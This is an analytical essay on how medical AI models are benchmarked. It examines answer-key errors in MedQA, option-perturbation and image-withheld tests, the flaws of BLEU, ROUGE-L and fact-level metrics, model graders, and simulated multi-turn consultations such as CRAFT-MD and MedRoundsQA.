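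Errors in an answer key are hard to catch because a reviewer who sees the official answer tends to find reasons for it. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a Google paper, describes an audit of MedQA that tries to limit this. Clinicians answered each question and judged whether any information was missing before they saw the key, and then they could revise their answers. If a clinician's final answer excluded the official one, the question was flagged for a possible key error, and if it included more than one option, the question was flagged as ambiguous. The researchers then recalculated accuracy without the faulty questions, using either a majority or a unanimous vote to decide which ones to drop. Some clinicians may still have deferred to the key once they saw it, so the method probably misses some errors.

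A disagreement with the answer key doesn't show who is right. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians who hadn't seen the key evaluated GPT-4's answers to 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which the model had got wrong according to the key. When a clinician disagreed with the key, the researchers couldn't tell whether the key was wrong, the clinician was wrong, or a clinician trained in the UK was applying British standards to an American question. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians how badly the model had done, which may have made them more suspicious of its answers.

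Such disagreements matter more as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 questions out of 1,000. A model whose answers are medically right 95% of the time will make about 49 real errors on the other 980 and will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 20, so mistakes in the key account for a bit under a third of its apparent errors. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is about two thirds, and a model that is always right would score 98%.

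To score 100% on this exam, a model would have to give 20 wrong answers that match errors in the key. Wrong keys therefore cast the same doubt on OpenEvidence's perfect score as unanswerable questions do. If the key was wrong for 1% of the 660 questions OpenEvidence answered, about seven of the answers marked correct were wrong.

Answer keys also go out of date. Yan and colleagues note that clinical guidelines change often but most benchmarks do not, so a model that follows the current guideline can be marked wrong. One remedy is to maintain a benchmark after publication. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) did this for MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations rather than exam questions. An automated audit flagged suspicious answers in 40 of its 55 types of question, and physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed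 at that stage. The paper also suggests keeping unanswerable cases and changing their key to "not available", so that a model gets credit for giving that answer.

### Changing the answer options

Even with unseen questions and an error-free answer key, a model may rely more on the answer options than on the case. The options limit the answer to four or five possibilities, some of which look wrong even to a reader who has skipped the question. The simplest check is to remove the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this, the mean accuracy of the 14 models they tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Google's medically trained MedGemma models had the two largest drops.

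Part of that fall has causes other than shallow understanding. The guessing formula for four options implies that a model with 82.3% accuracy could answer about 76% of the questions without guessing, so guessing accounts for roughly 6 of the 31 points. Many exam questions also ask which of the following is most likely or most appropriate. Without the list, a model may give a sensible answer that isn't the one in the key, and the grader will mark it wrong. Still, the experiment shows that an exam score greatly overstates how often a model would give the expected answer without seeing the options.

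Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a smaller change, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" and leaving everything else alone. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes one of the questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves without treatment, so the correct answer was "Reassurance". With that option gone, a model that understands the condition should choose "None of the other answers".

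The researchers altered 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. (The text and the table of the paper disagree about which of the three lost how much.)

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching because they consider the medical reasoning the same in both versions. But in the original, a model has to find the best option, while in the altered version it has to be sure that every listed option is bad. The second task is harder when the second-best option is something a reasonable doctor might do, and the researchers didn't give the altered questions to doctors for comparison. The sample is also small, and the true drop for DeepSeek-R1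 could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. Still, Llama's 38-point drop is hard to explain by the added difficulty alone. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost much less than the others, so the problem may well be smaller in late-2026 models.

Other researchers write new questions to test whether models answer out of habit. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* introduces M-ARC, one of the sets in the Medmarks suite. Its questions look like familiar exam cases but contain a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the *Einstellung* effect. Models including o1 did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident in their wrong answers.

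Researchers can also change the story around a medical problem while leaving the problem itself the same. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) did this in text with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a judgment it had previously got right, while the other three stayed correct. On questions about which problem was more urgent, all four models changed their verdict only about 5% of the time. The effect therefore depends on both the model and the kind of change.

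### Image questions without the image

The best-known experiments on withheld information use images, so their results don't carry over directly to text-only sets such as MedQA. Gu (2025) is the preprint of a stress test that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The test uses questions with pictures from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. Clinicians who rated the sets agreed that most JAMA questions can be solved from the text, so the small drop on those questions is little evidence of whether GPT-5 can read an image.

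A stricter test withheld the images from NEJM questions that can't be answered without them. With five options, guessing should score about 20%. GPT-5 and o3 both scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. A doctor should also decline if the scan is missing, but under ordinary exam scoring GPT-4o had by far the worst result.

Gu then replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones and kept the correct option. The table shows accuracy with the original options and with all four wrong options replaced.

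| Model | No image, original options | No image, new wrong options | Image, original options | Image, new wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 17.1% | 58.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% |

With new wrong options and no image, the four models that had beaten chance fell back to it. If they had simply memorised the answers, they would still have picked them, since the correct option was still on the list. The original wrong options must have helped, perhaps because the models could eliminate some of them from the text alone. With the image, accuracy rose sharply, probably because the new options sounded plausible but didn't fit the picture. So the models were using both the images and cues unrelated to them.

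Reordering the options alone had a weaker effect. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%, and o4-mini's didn't change. The percentages imply a set of about 175 questions, which makes the margin of error around 7 points, so a drop of this size could be noise. In another test, Gu swapped the picture for one that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. That drop would be a failure if answers were scored against the new picture, but the right response if the old key still applied, and the results table doesn't show which key was used.

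An audit of the models' written reasoning found that some correct answers came with false explanations, including descriptions of features that weren't in the image. Accuracy doesn't reflect these errors because it depends only on which answer letter the model chose.

### What a high score does establish

Despite these problems, high exam accuracy is still good evidence that a model can recall a wide range of medical facts. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 national medical exams. They scored between 95.6% (Grok-4) and 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and Gemini answered 93.2% of the difficult questions correctly. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, but leaks alone are unlikely to explain such consistent results across countries and languages. Exams also test some applied reasoning,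 since many questions require combining a patient's history with laboratory values to choose a next step.

Multiple-choice exams are also cheap and objective to score, and anyone can rerun the same questions on a new model and compare the result with one from 2023. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, they needed another language model to grade the answers, and that model could make mistakes.

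The multiple-choice format also makes it easy to check a model's confidence against its accuracy, because the model assigns a probability to each answer letter. When GPT-4 gave its choice a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. Nori and colleagues note that researchers have no settled way to make this check for long answers.

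These are good reasons to use exams to narrow down a list of models. The position paper *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* accepts this use but argues that benchmarks don't justify deployment, noting that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares relying on exam scores to judging a driver by the written test alone.

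The writer of an exam question has already gathered the facts, so the model never has to question a patient. CRAFT-MD turns exam cases into dialogue to test whether a model can gather the facts itself. Exam questions also rarely require a model to notice that a crucial fact is missing, and they never require it to explain anything to a patient. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) lists patient communication and writing clinical notes among the main kinds of medical work that a benchmark should cover.

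Models that do well on exams do much worse on some clinical tasks. According to Medical Economics (2026), they handled fewer than half of the tasks in BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical data. On LiveMedBench, 35% to 48% of failures came from not adapting medical knowledge to the particular patient. Besides multiple-choice questions, the third step of the US licensing exam includes 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient whose condition changes. Nori and colleagues left these simulations out when they tested GPT-4.

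## Encyclopedia questions scored against a reference answer

Huatuo-26M, a Chinese collection of 26,504,088 question-and-answer pairs, is one large source of encyclopedia questions and reference answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe its construction in *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset*.

### How an article becomes a question

The team collected 8,699 disease entries and 2,736 medicine entries from Chinese Wikipedia, plus 226,432 articles from a health website. They split each article into section titles and the paragraphs under them, dropped titles that appeared fewer than five times, and wrote templates to turn the remaining 733 titles into questions.

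For example, the Wikipedia entry on fever has a section called "Measurement". The template turns this into "How should fever be measured?" and the paragraph becomes the reference answer. The reference answer gives 37.2°C in the armpit as one threshold for fever. But the same entry says doctors don't agree on an upper limit for normal temperature, so a model could give a different threshold and still be right.

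The other pairs came from databases of linked medical facts and from an online consultation service. One database question is about additional treatments for airway suctioning, and the whole reference answer is "Adequate rehydration". In one consultation pair, a parent asks how to tell whether a three-year-old has swallowed a fruit candy, and a doctor replies that the child has, as long as there is no sign of choking.

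In the later published version of the paper, *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three physicians checked 100 answers from each source.

| Source | Pairs | Mean question length (characters) | Mean answer length (characters) | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and articles | 364,066 | 11.5 | 540.4 | 88% |
| Knowledge bases | 798,444 | 15.8 | 35.9 | 79% |
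| Consultation records | 25,341,578 | 46.0 | 117.3 | 71% |

Encyclopedia pairs make up 1.4% of the collection. The test set is a random 1% of all pairs, so about 96% of it should be consultations. A score on it therefore mostly measures how closely a model's answers resemble doctors' short replies on one website. If the physicians' figures hold for the whole set, more than a quarter of the reference answers are inaccurate.

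### Counting shared words

The traditional way to compare an answer with a reference is to count the words they share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses the share $p_n$ of the answer's n-grams that also appear in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n\right).$$

$BP$ is a penalty for short answers. It is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference.

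ROUGE-L, which comes from summarization, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, then

$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the model's text divided by the total number of n-grams. It measures variety and doesn't use the reference answer.

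Suppose the reference is "take aspirin daily". One model writes "do not take aspirin daily" and another writes "one aspirin every morning".

| Answer | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not take aspirin daily | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| one aspirin every morning | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

The answer that reverses the advice contains all three reference words in order, so $L = 3$, $P = 3/5$ and $R = 1$, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.75. The correct paraphrase shares only the word "aspirin". Some papers, such as *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), use a version of ROUGE-L without $P$, which gives the reversed advice a perfect score of 1.

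Longer answers make the problem worse. If a model copied a 540-character encyclopedia answer but added one character meaning "not", the altered answer would still have a ROUGE-L of 0.999.

### What HuatuoGPT's scores measure

Zhang and colleagues tested HuatuoGPT, GPT-3.5-turbo and the small, older model T5 on Huatuo-26M. They report BLEU and ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Fine-tuned on Huatuo-26M for this test | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Distinct-2 |
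|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Yes | 8.46 | 24.85 | 0.68 |
| HuatuoGPT | No | 4.40 | 17.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 1.13 | 12.46 | 0.89 |

T5 probably scored twice as high as GPT-3.5-turbo because it learned from one pass through the training pairs how doctors on the website phrase their replies and how much they write, not because it had twice the medical knowledge. Before fine-tuning, its ROUGE-L was 0.63 out of 100. Length alone makes a large difference. The average reference answer has about 120 characters, so a 480-character answer that contained every word of it in order would score only 40.

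The ranking therefore shows how closely each model's wording matches the reference, which isn't the same as medical quality. Doctors who compared single-turn answers preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT only 52% of the time, although its ROUGE-L was 44% higher. Zhang and colleagues doubted that word overlap suits medicine and called for sounder metrics.

The choice of metric can also change which model scores higher. Zhang and colleagues write that HuatuoGPT outperforms the fine-tuned T5 on cMedQA2, another Chinese question set. HuatuoGPT scores higher on BLEU-1 (25.37 against 20.88), but T5 scores higher on ROUGE-L (20.11 against 17.36).

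An experiment with a search system gives an idea of how many good answers a single reference misses. When the system looked for answers to the encyclopedia questions in the Huatuo-26M collection, its top five results included the stored answer for only 16% of the questions. But Wang and colleagues report that when general practitioners read the top five results for a sample of questions, they found an answer that directly addressed the question in 54% of cases.

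Sometimes the alternative answer is better than the reference. According to one reference answer, prostate calcification must be treated, and patients should avoid long bicycle rides and sitting in damp places. For the same question, the search system found a doctor's reply that simple calcification usually causes no symptoms and needs no treatment. A model that gave the doctor's answer would get a low score, even though that answer is closer to standard practice.

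Even doctors' answers score poorly when compared with other doctors' answers. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) took wound-care questions with three answers each from doctors and scored one answer against the other two. The doctors' answers had a ROUGE-L of 0.44 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, while GPT-4o's had 0.45 and 0.50. But human experts rated the doctors' answers 0.975 out of 1, and GPT-4o's 0.86 in English and 0.66 in Chinese. The ROUGE-L comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because its answers were scored against three references instead of two. That could explain the small ROUGE-L gap in English, but probably not the larger one in Chinese.

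### Comparing meanings and single facts

Embedding similarity gives credit for paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in its context, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore, the best-known method, pairs each word $s$ of the answer $S$ with the most similar word $r$ of the reference $R$, and then does the same in the other direction:

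$$P = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max_{r \in R} \cos(s, r), \qquad R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{s \in S} \cos(r, s).$$

The score combines the two in the same way as ROUGE-L. "Every morning" now gets credit for resembling "daily". But "do not take aspirin daily" still contains a close match for every word of the reference, so it should score well too. *ReEvalMed* (2025) tested metrics on medical reports with deliberate errors and found that BERT-based similarity tolerated harmless rewording but didn't penalize clinically significant errors enough.

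Fact-level scoring deals with this by using a language model to split the answer into short statements, then a model to check each one against a trusted source. In FActScore, the original version, the score is the share of statements that are supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among FActScore's assumptions that every fact matters equally. A wrong dose therefore lowers the score no more than a wrong date of discovery.

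The result also depends heavily on how the model splits the answer. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) used three splitting methods to score 300 doctors' replies from Reddit, which a language model had rewritten in a friendlier style.

| Splitting method | Mean claims per answer | Supported by GPT-4o's own knowledge | Supported by medical texts | Supported by the doctor's original reply |
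|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% | 81% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% | 93% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% | 94% |

Scores for the same answers range from 32% to 94%. FActScore was designed for biographies and often distorts medical advice when extracting claims. It extracted "The tests are rare" from a sentence that begins "If the tests are rare or uncommon", although the doctor never made that claim. VeriScore makes fewer such errors but leaves out a lot of content, and it extracted no claims to check from 44 of the 300 answers.

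Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three methods penalizes an answer for what it leaves out. If a patient reported chest pain, a reply that said only "Smoking is bad for the heart" could score 100%.

A reference answer may also omit true statements. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of clinical summaries, therefore labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. If the reference recommends daily aspirin, the claim "do not take aspirin daily" is labeled contradicted. A correct cause of stomach pain that the reference leaves out is labeled not addressed. Researchers still have to decide whether to deduct points for unaddressed claims.

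### Giving the reference to a model grader

A model grader can read the question, the reference and the answer together and judge whether the answer is acceptable. In the English question sets that Yim and colleagues tested, the best model grader agreed only modestly with experts. Its average correlation with their ratings was 0.40 to 0.43, compared with 0.20 to 0.41 for BERTScore and 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

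In Chinese, BERTScore did at least as well as the model graders on two of three sets. Yim and colleagues suggest this is because the answers were shorter. Another likely reason is that the Chinese rater judged consistency with the reference, which is close to what BERTScore measures, while the English raters could disagree with the reference.

GPT-4o's grades correlated much better with experts' grades when it had a reference answer. On skin questions, the average correlation rose from 0.18 without a reference to 0.42 with one, then fell slightly to 0.38 with three, perhaps because the references conflicted. On wound questions, it rose steadily from 0.24 with no reference to 0.38 with three. Newer graders have more medical knowledge and may benefit less from a reference.

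Some papers report much higher agreement. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a model grader's scores correlated at 0.978 with the verdicts of two final-year medical students, compared with 0.802 for BERTScore. But these correlations are between average scores for whole models, so errors on individual answers can cancel out. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a Bangla benchmark, compared a model grader with physicians on 600 answers and found a rank correlation of only 0.53.

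The grader in that study was also too generous. It gave GPT-5-Mini 80.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.5%, while human graders gave them 57.6% and 65.7%. The order was the same, but a gap of eight points had shrunk to two. (The paper blames a bias towards fluent, confident text.)

Word-overlap metrics and model graders can also rank models differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on synthetic conversations between patients and doctors. On 84 test dialogues, fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L from 0.170 to 0.206 and BLEU from 0.003 to 0.022. GPT-4 scored 20 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave the original model slightly higher scores on all four criteria, including accuracy (2.80 against 2.65).

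The evidence for this disagreement, which Sun and colleagues call profound, is weak. None of GPT-4's preferences was statistically significant, and with only 20 questions the fine-tuned model could easily be as good as the original or somewhat better. ChatGPT had written the reference dialogues, so the gain in overlap shows that the model learned to write more like ChatGPT. No clinician read the answers, so we can't tell from the study which method was right.

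### When the right answer changes

Reference answers go out of date, just as exam keys do. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) built 1,535 questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarize the evidence on a treatment and are sometimes updated. For 512 of the questions, a later review reached a different verdict.

Outdated reference answers can make an improved model look worse. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on newer clinical guidance and tested them on lung cancer questions with outdated reference answers. Every updated model scored lower than the original.

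One remedy is to store the old answer alongside the new one. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) does this in multiple-choice questions, where one option follows the current guideline and another follows its predecessor. Choosing the older option can show that a model is out of date. Free-text answers are harder to score because they can mix old and new advice or include only part of a change, two of the error types in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026). Such an answer could share most of its words with the current reference and still give the wrong dose.

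Some answers depend on the patient, and putting a date on the reference doesn't solve that. Daily aspirin is common advice after a heart attack but can be dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer. An encyclopedia paragraph can account for some of these differences by listing conditions. The fever entry, for instance, says that a mild, temporary fever doesn't always need treatment, then discusses people with heart disease and the elderly. Such a reference works reasonably well for general questions, and better for definitions and mechanisms, which rarely depend on the patient.

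Scoring against a reference answer works less well for a question like "Should I take aspirin?" The best reply may be to ask about heart disease, ulcers and other medicines, but that reply gets no credit if the reference answer is yes or no. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one static answer may not be enough for a consultation, since treatment depends on things like age, other symptoms and the stage of the illness. They suggest that a model may have to find these out over several turns of dialogue.

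## Simulated consultations over several turns

In a simulated consultation, the tested model plays the doctor, and a simulated patient answers its questions from a case record. The test can therefore reward a model for asking about ulcers before it recommends aspirin. Medical schools examine students in much the same way, with actors as patients, but actors are too slow for testing dozens of models. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues estimate that people would need about 500 hours to play the patient in 10,000 short conversations and another 650 hours to assess them. Their system, CRAFT-MD, completes the same number in two to three days, plus about 16 hours of checking by experts.

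### One run, from complaint to diagnosis

Suppose a case record describes a 34-year-old woman with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The researchers first decide which facts she volunteers, which the model has to ask for, and which only a test can reveal.

| Fact in the record | How the model can learn it |
|---|---|
| Her chest has hurt since this morning | She volunteers it |
| The pain is sharp and gets worse when she breathes in | Ask about the pain |
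| She is short of breath | Ask about other symptoms |
| She took an eleven-hour flight four days ago | Ask about travel |
| Her left calf is swollen | Ask about her legs |
| She takes a contraceptive pill | Ask about medicines |
| A chest scan shows a clot | Order the scan |
| Diagnosis: pulmonary embolism | Not available |

The model reads the opening complaint and asks what the pain is like. The simulated patient replies that it is sharp and hurts more when she breathes in. The model asks about recent travel and learns about the flight. It then orders the scan, receives the result and names pulmonary embolism, which ends the run. If it had kept asking questions, a turn limit would have forced it to give a diagnosis. A grader, usually a language model, then checks whether the diagnosis matches the record, allowing for synonyms.

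CRAFT-MD follows this outline, without the scan, for 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. The patient program is instructed to answer in lay language, and the tested model is instructed to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history until it is confident.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) builds a more controlled version from 1,387 exam and journal cases. GPT-4o sorted each case into a form with 24 categories of clinical information, and three resident physicians corrected the forms. The patient program sees the form without the diagnosis, while the tested model sees only a short chart note and has up to 20 turns.

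### Outcome, process and rated quality

An outcome score is the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis. Process scores describe how the model reached its diagnosis, for example how many of the available facts it obtained, how many turns it took and which tests it ordered. In the example above, the model obtained two of the five available facts, so its coverage was 40%, and it ordered one scan.

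A model that ordered the scan immediately would have the same outcome score but a coverage of zero. This difference matters because models seem to recommend many tests. Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the models' tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'.

MedRoundsQA measures coverage by averaging over its $N$ cases:

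$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{slots obtained in case } i}{\text{filled slots in case } i}.$$

This gives every slot the same weight, although one well-chosen question can be more useful than ten routine ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a later reasoning model from the HuatuoGPT family, obtained 37% of the slots, the most of any model. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, obtained only 14% but diagnosed more cases correctly (42% versus 36%).

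Some of the coverage figures are also hard to believe. GPT-4o took 13.6 turns on average, and the model grader rated 97% of its questions relevant, yet its coverage was 10%, which is at most two or three slots. GPT-4o may have asked about the same few things repeatedly, the measure may miss some of what the patient reveals, or the chart note may already have supplied facts that the formula still counts as missing.

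The third kind of score is a rating of the whole conversation. Bao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DISC-MedLLM*, used ratings to test their own Chinese medical model on 313 cases. GPT-3.5 played the patient for three rounds, and GPT-4 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Proactivity: the model asks clearly for more information when it has too little.
- Accuracy: its diagnosis or advice contains no factual errors or hasty conclusions.
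- Helpfulness: it gives clear, practical help with the patient's concern.
- Linguistic quality: it understands the patient and replies fluently.

The cases came from three sources: 73 detailed clinical cases, 120 patient questions from six hospital departments, and 120 questions grouped by what the patient wanted to know. The table shows the ratings for the 73 clinical cases.

| Model | Average | Accuracy | Proactivity | Helpfulness | Linguistic quality |
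|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC-MedLLM | 4.69 | 4.47 | 4.64 | 4.66 | 4.99 |
| HuatuoGPT (13B) | 4.68 | 4.62 | 4.40 | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4 | 4.64 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.75 | 4.96 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 4.64 | 4.58 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.30 | 4.55 | 5.00 |
| BianQue-2 | 4.38 | 4.36 | 3.97 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

DISC-MedLLM has the highest average, but its lead over HuatuoGPT is only 0.01 points, which is too small to be meaningful on 73 cases. It ranks fifth of six on accuracy and leads because it asks more questions and the average weights proactivity and accuracy equally. If accuracy counted double, it would drop to third, behind HuatuoGPT and GPT-4.

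On the other 240 cases, GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 second. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because patients in those cases ask clearer questions, which general models handle well. The claim in their introduction that DISC-MedLLM did better overall than GPT-3.5 in simulated consultations therefore holds only for the smallest of the three sets. (GPT-4 was also rating its own conversations, which is another reason for caution.)

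Three rounds is also very short. Bao and colleagues mention that online consultations about children average around 40 turns, half of them about symptoms.

### What models lose when they have to ask

Researchers give a model the whole case at once and then run the same case as a conversation, to measure how much accuracy it loses when it has to ask for the information. The table compares accuracy in the two formats when the model has to name the diagnosis without answer options.

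| Test | Model | Whole case at once | Conversation | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | GPT-3.5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45% |
| CRAFT-MD | GPT-4 | 48.6% | 26.4% | 54% |
| MedRoundsQA | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 47% |
| MedRoundsQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 39% |
| MedRoundsQA | HuatuoGPT-o1 | 60.6% | 35.9% | 59% |
| MedRoundsQA | GLM-5 | 64.7% | 31.2% | 48% |
| MedRoundsQA | Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 58% |

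CRAFT-MD is now mainly of historical interest, since its strongest text model was an early GPT-4. (The paper dates that version to November 2024, but the journal accepted the paper a month earlier, so 2023 seems more likely.) MedRoundsQA uses different cases, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but Kimi-K2.5 lost about as large a share of its accuracy as GPT-4 had. Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points across the 15 models in MedRoundsQA. Phi-4 had the smallest drop, but it diagnosed only 33% of the cases correctly even with all the facts.

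The drop has at least two possible causes. The model may fail to obtain the important facts, or it may obtain them but fail to put them together because they are scattered over many messages. Johri and colleagues separated the two by rewriting each finished conversation as a single paragraph, containing only what the patient had revealed, and asking the model for a diagnosis again.

With four answer options, GPT-4 scored 82.0% on the original cases, 62.7% in conversation and 66.9% on the summaries. Without options, it scored 26.4% in conversation and 27.2% on the summaries. Facts being scattered across the conversation therefore explains only a small part of the drop. Most of it must come from facts that never came up or that the patient described less precisely in everyday language.

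Some of that loss is unavoidable. One of Johri and colleagues' cases describes a man with a blistering rash and notes that the blisters broke only under firmer pressure. A doctor learns this by touching the blisters, and a patient is unlikely to mention it. So even a perfect interviewer would do worse in conversation than with the full case, and the size of the drop alone doesn't show how badly a model asks questions.

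Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians question the same simulated patient that the models questioned, about 60 cases. The residents diagnosed 48% correctly in an average of about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12 turns. The models missed something that a doctor could have found. But the residents never saw the full records, so we don't know how much accuracy they lost by having to ask questions.

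Mohamed and colleagues call the 60 cases difficult, which is doubtful because GPT-4o scored 28% on them, close to its 32% on the whole benchmark and far above its 10% on the cases the benchmark rates as hard. The comparison also left out Kimi-K2.5, the best model in the main test.

Longer consultations don't seem to solve the problem. In MedRoundsQA, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, although the models' questions stayed relevant. The paper also examines 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had enough evidence but hedged between diagnoses or recommended a general work-up. Another 13% ended with a diagnosis that was too broad, and 9% with no usable diagnosis.

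Whether hedging is a failure depends on what the model is for. Suppose it told the woman with chest pain that she might have a clot in her lung or pneumonia and should go to an emergency department immediately. A test that requires a single diagnosis would probably score that answer zero, even though the advice is right and could save her life.

### Long conversations without a simulated patient

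Two other benchmarks test long conversations by giving the model stored ones, so neither is interactive in the sense of *Beyond Single-Turn*.

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 threads from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified health professionals questions. They tested five models on 238 of the threads. Each model answered the patient's questions in order, with its own earlier answers visible, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's. An answer got full marks only if its explanation, next steps, warnings and urgency all matched the physician's. An answer with one important omission got half marks, and a wrong or dangerous one got zero.

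GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3. To test whether early mistakes mislead the models later, Munnangi and Savage replaced each model's earlier answers with the physician's. Claude Haiku's score on the third question rose to 50.8, but GPT-5's fell further, to 50.0. They conclude that scores drop because the later questions are harder.

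That is probably part of the explanation, but "harder" may only mean that the physician's answer is harder to match. The patient wrote each follow-up in response to a particular physician, and a model needs to include everything that physician did to get full marks. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. After reading a few short answers, GPT-5 may have written shorter ones and left out warnings, which would explain why correct context lowered its score. This is a guess, and comparing answer lengths would test it. Munnangi and Savage also hadn't yet checked GPT-4o's verdicts against physicians' ratings.

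They report that GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time just after a wrong answer but only 6.3% after a correct one. They describe this as errors compounding, but the experiment with the physician's answers suggests that the better explanation for GPT-5 is that some threads are harder than others. A hard thread will produce several wrong answers in a row even if none of them causes the next.

Munnangi and Savage also measure how consistent a model is within a conversation. If $s_{c,t}$ is the score for answer $t$ in conversation $c$, on a scale of 0 to 1, and $C$ is the set of conversations, then

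$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\max_t s_{c,t} - \min_t s_{c,t}\right).$$

Consistency matters to patients because they cannot tell from the conversation which answers are bad. In 28% of its conversations, Claude Haiku gave at least one fully correct answer and one completely wrong one. But consistency needs to be reported alongside accuracy, since a model that was always wrong would be perfectly consistent. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent of the five models and also the least accurate.

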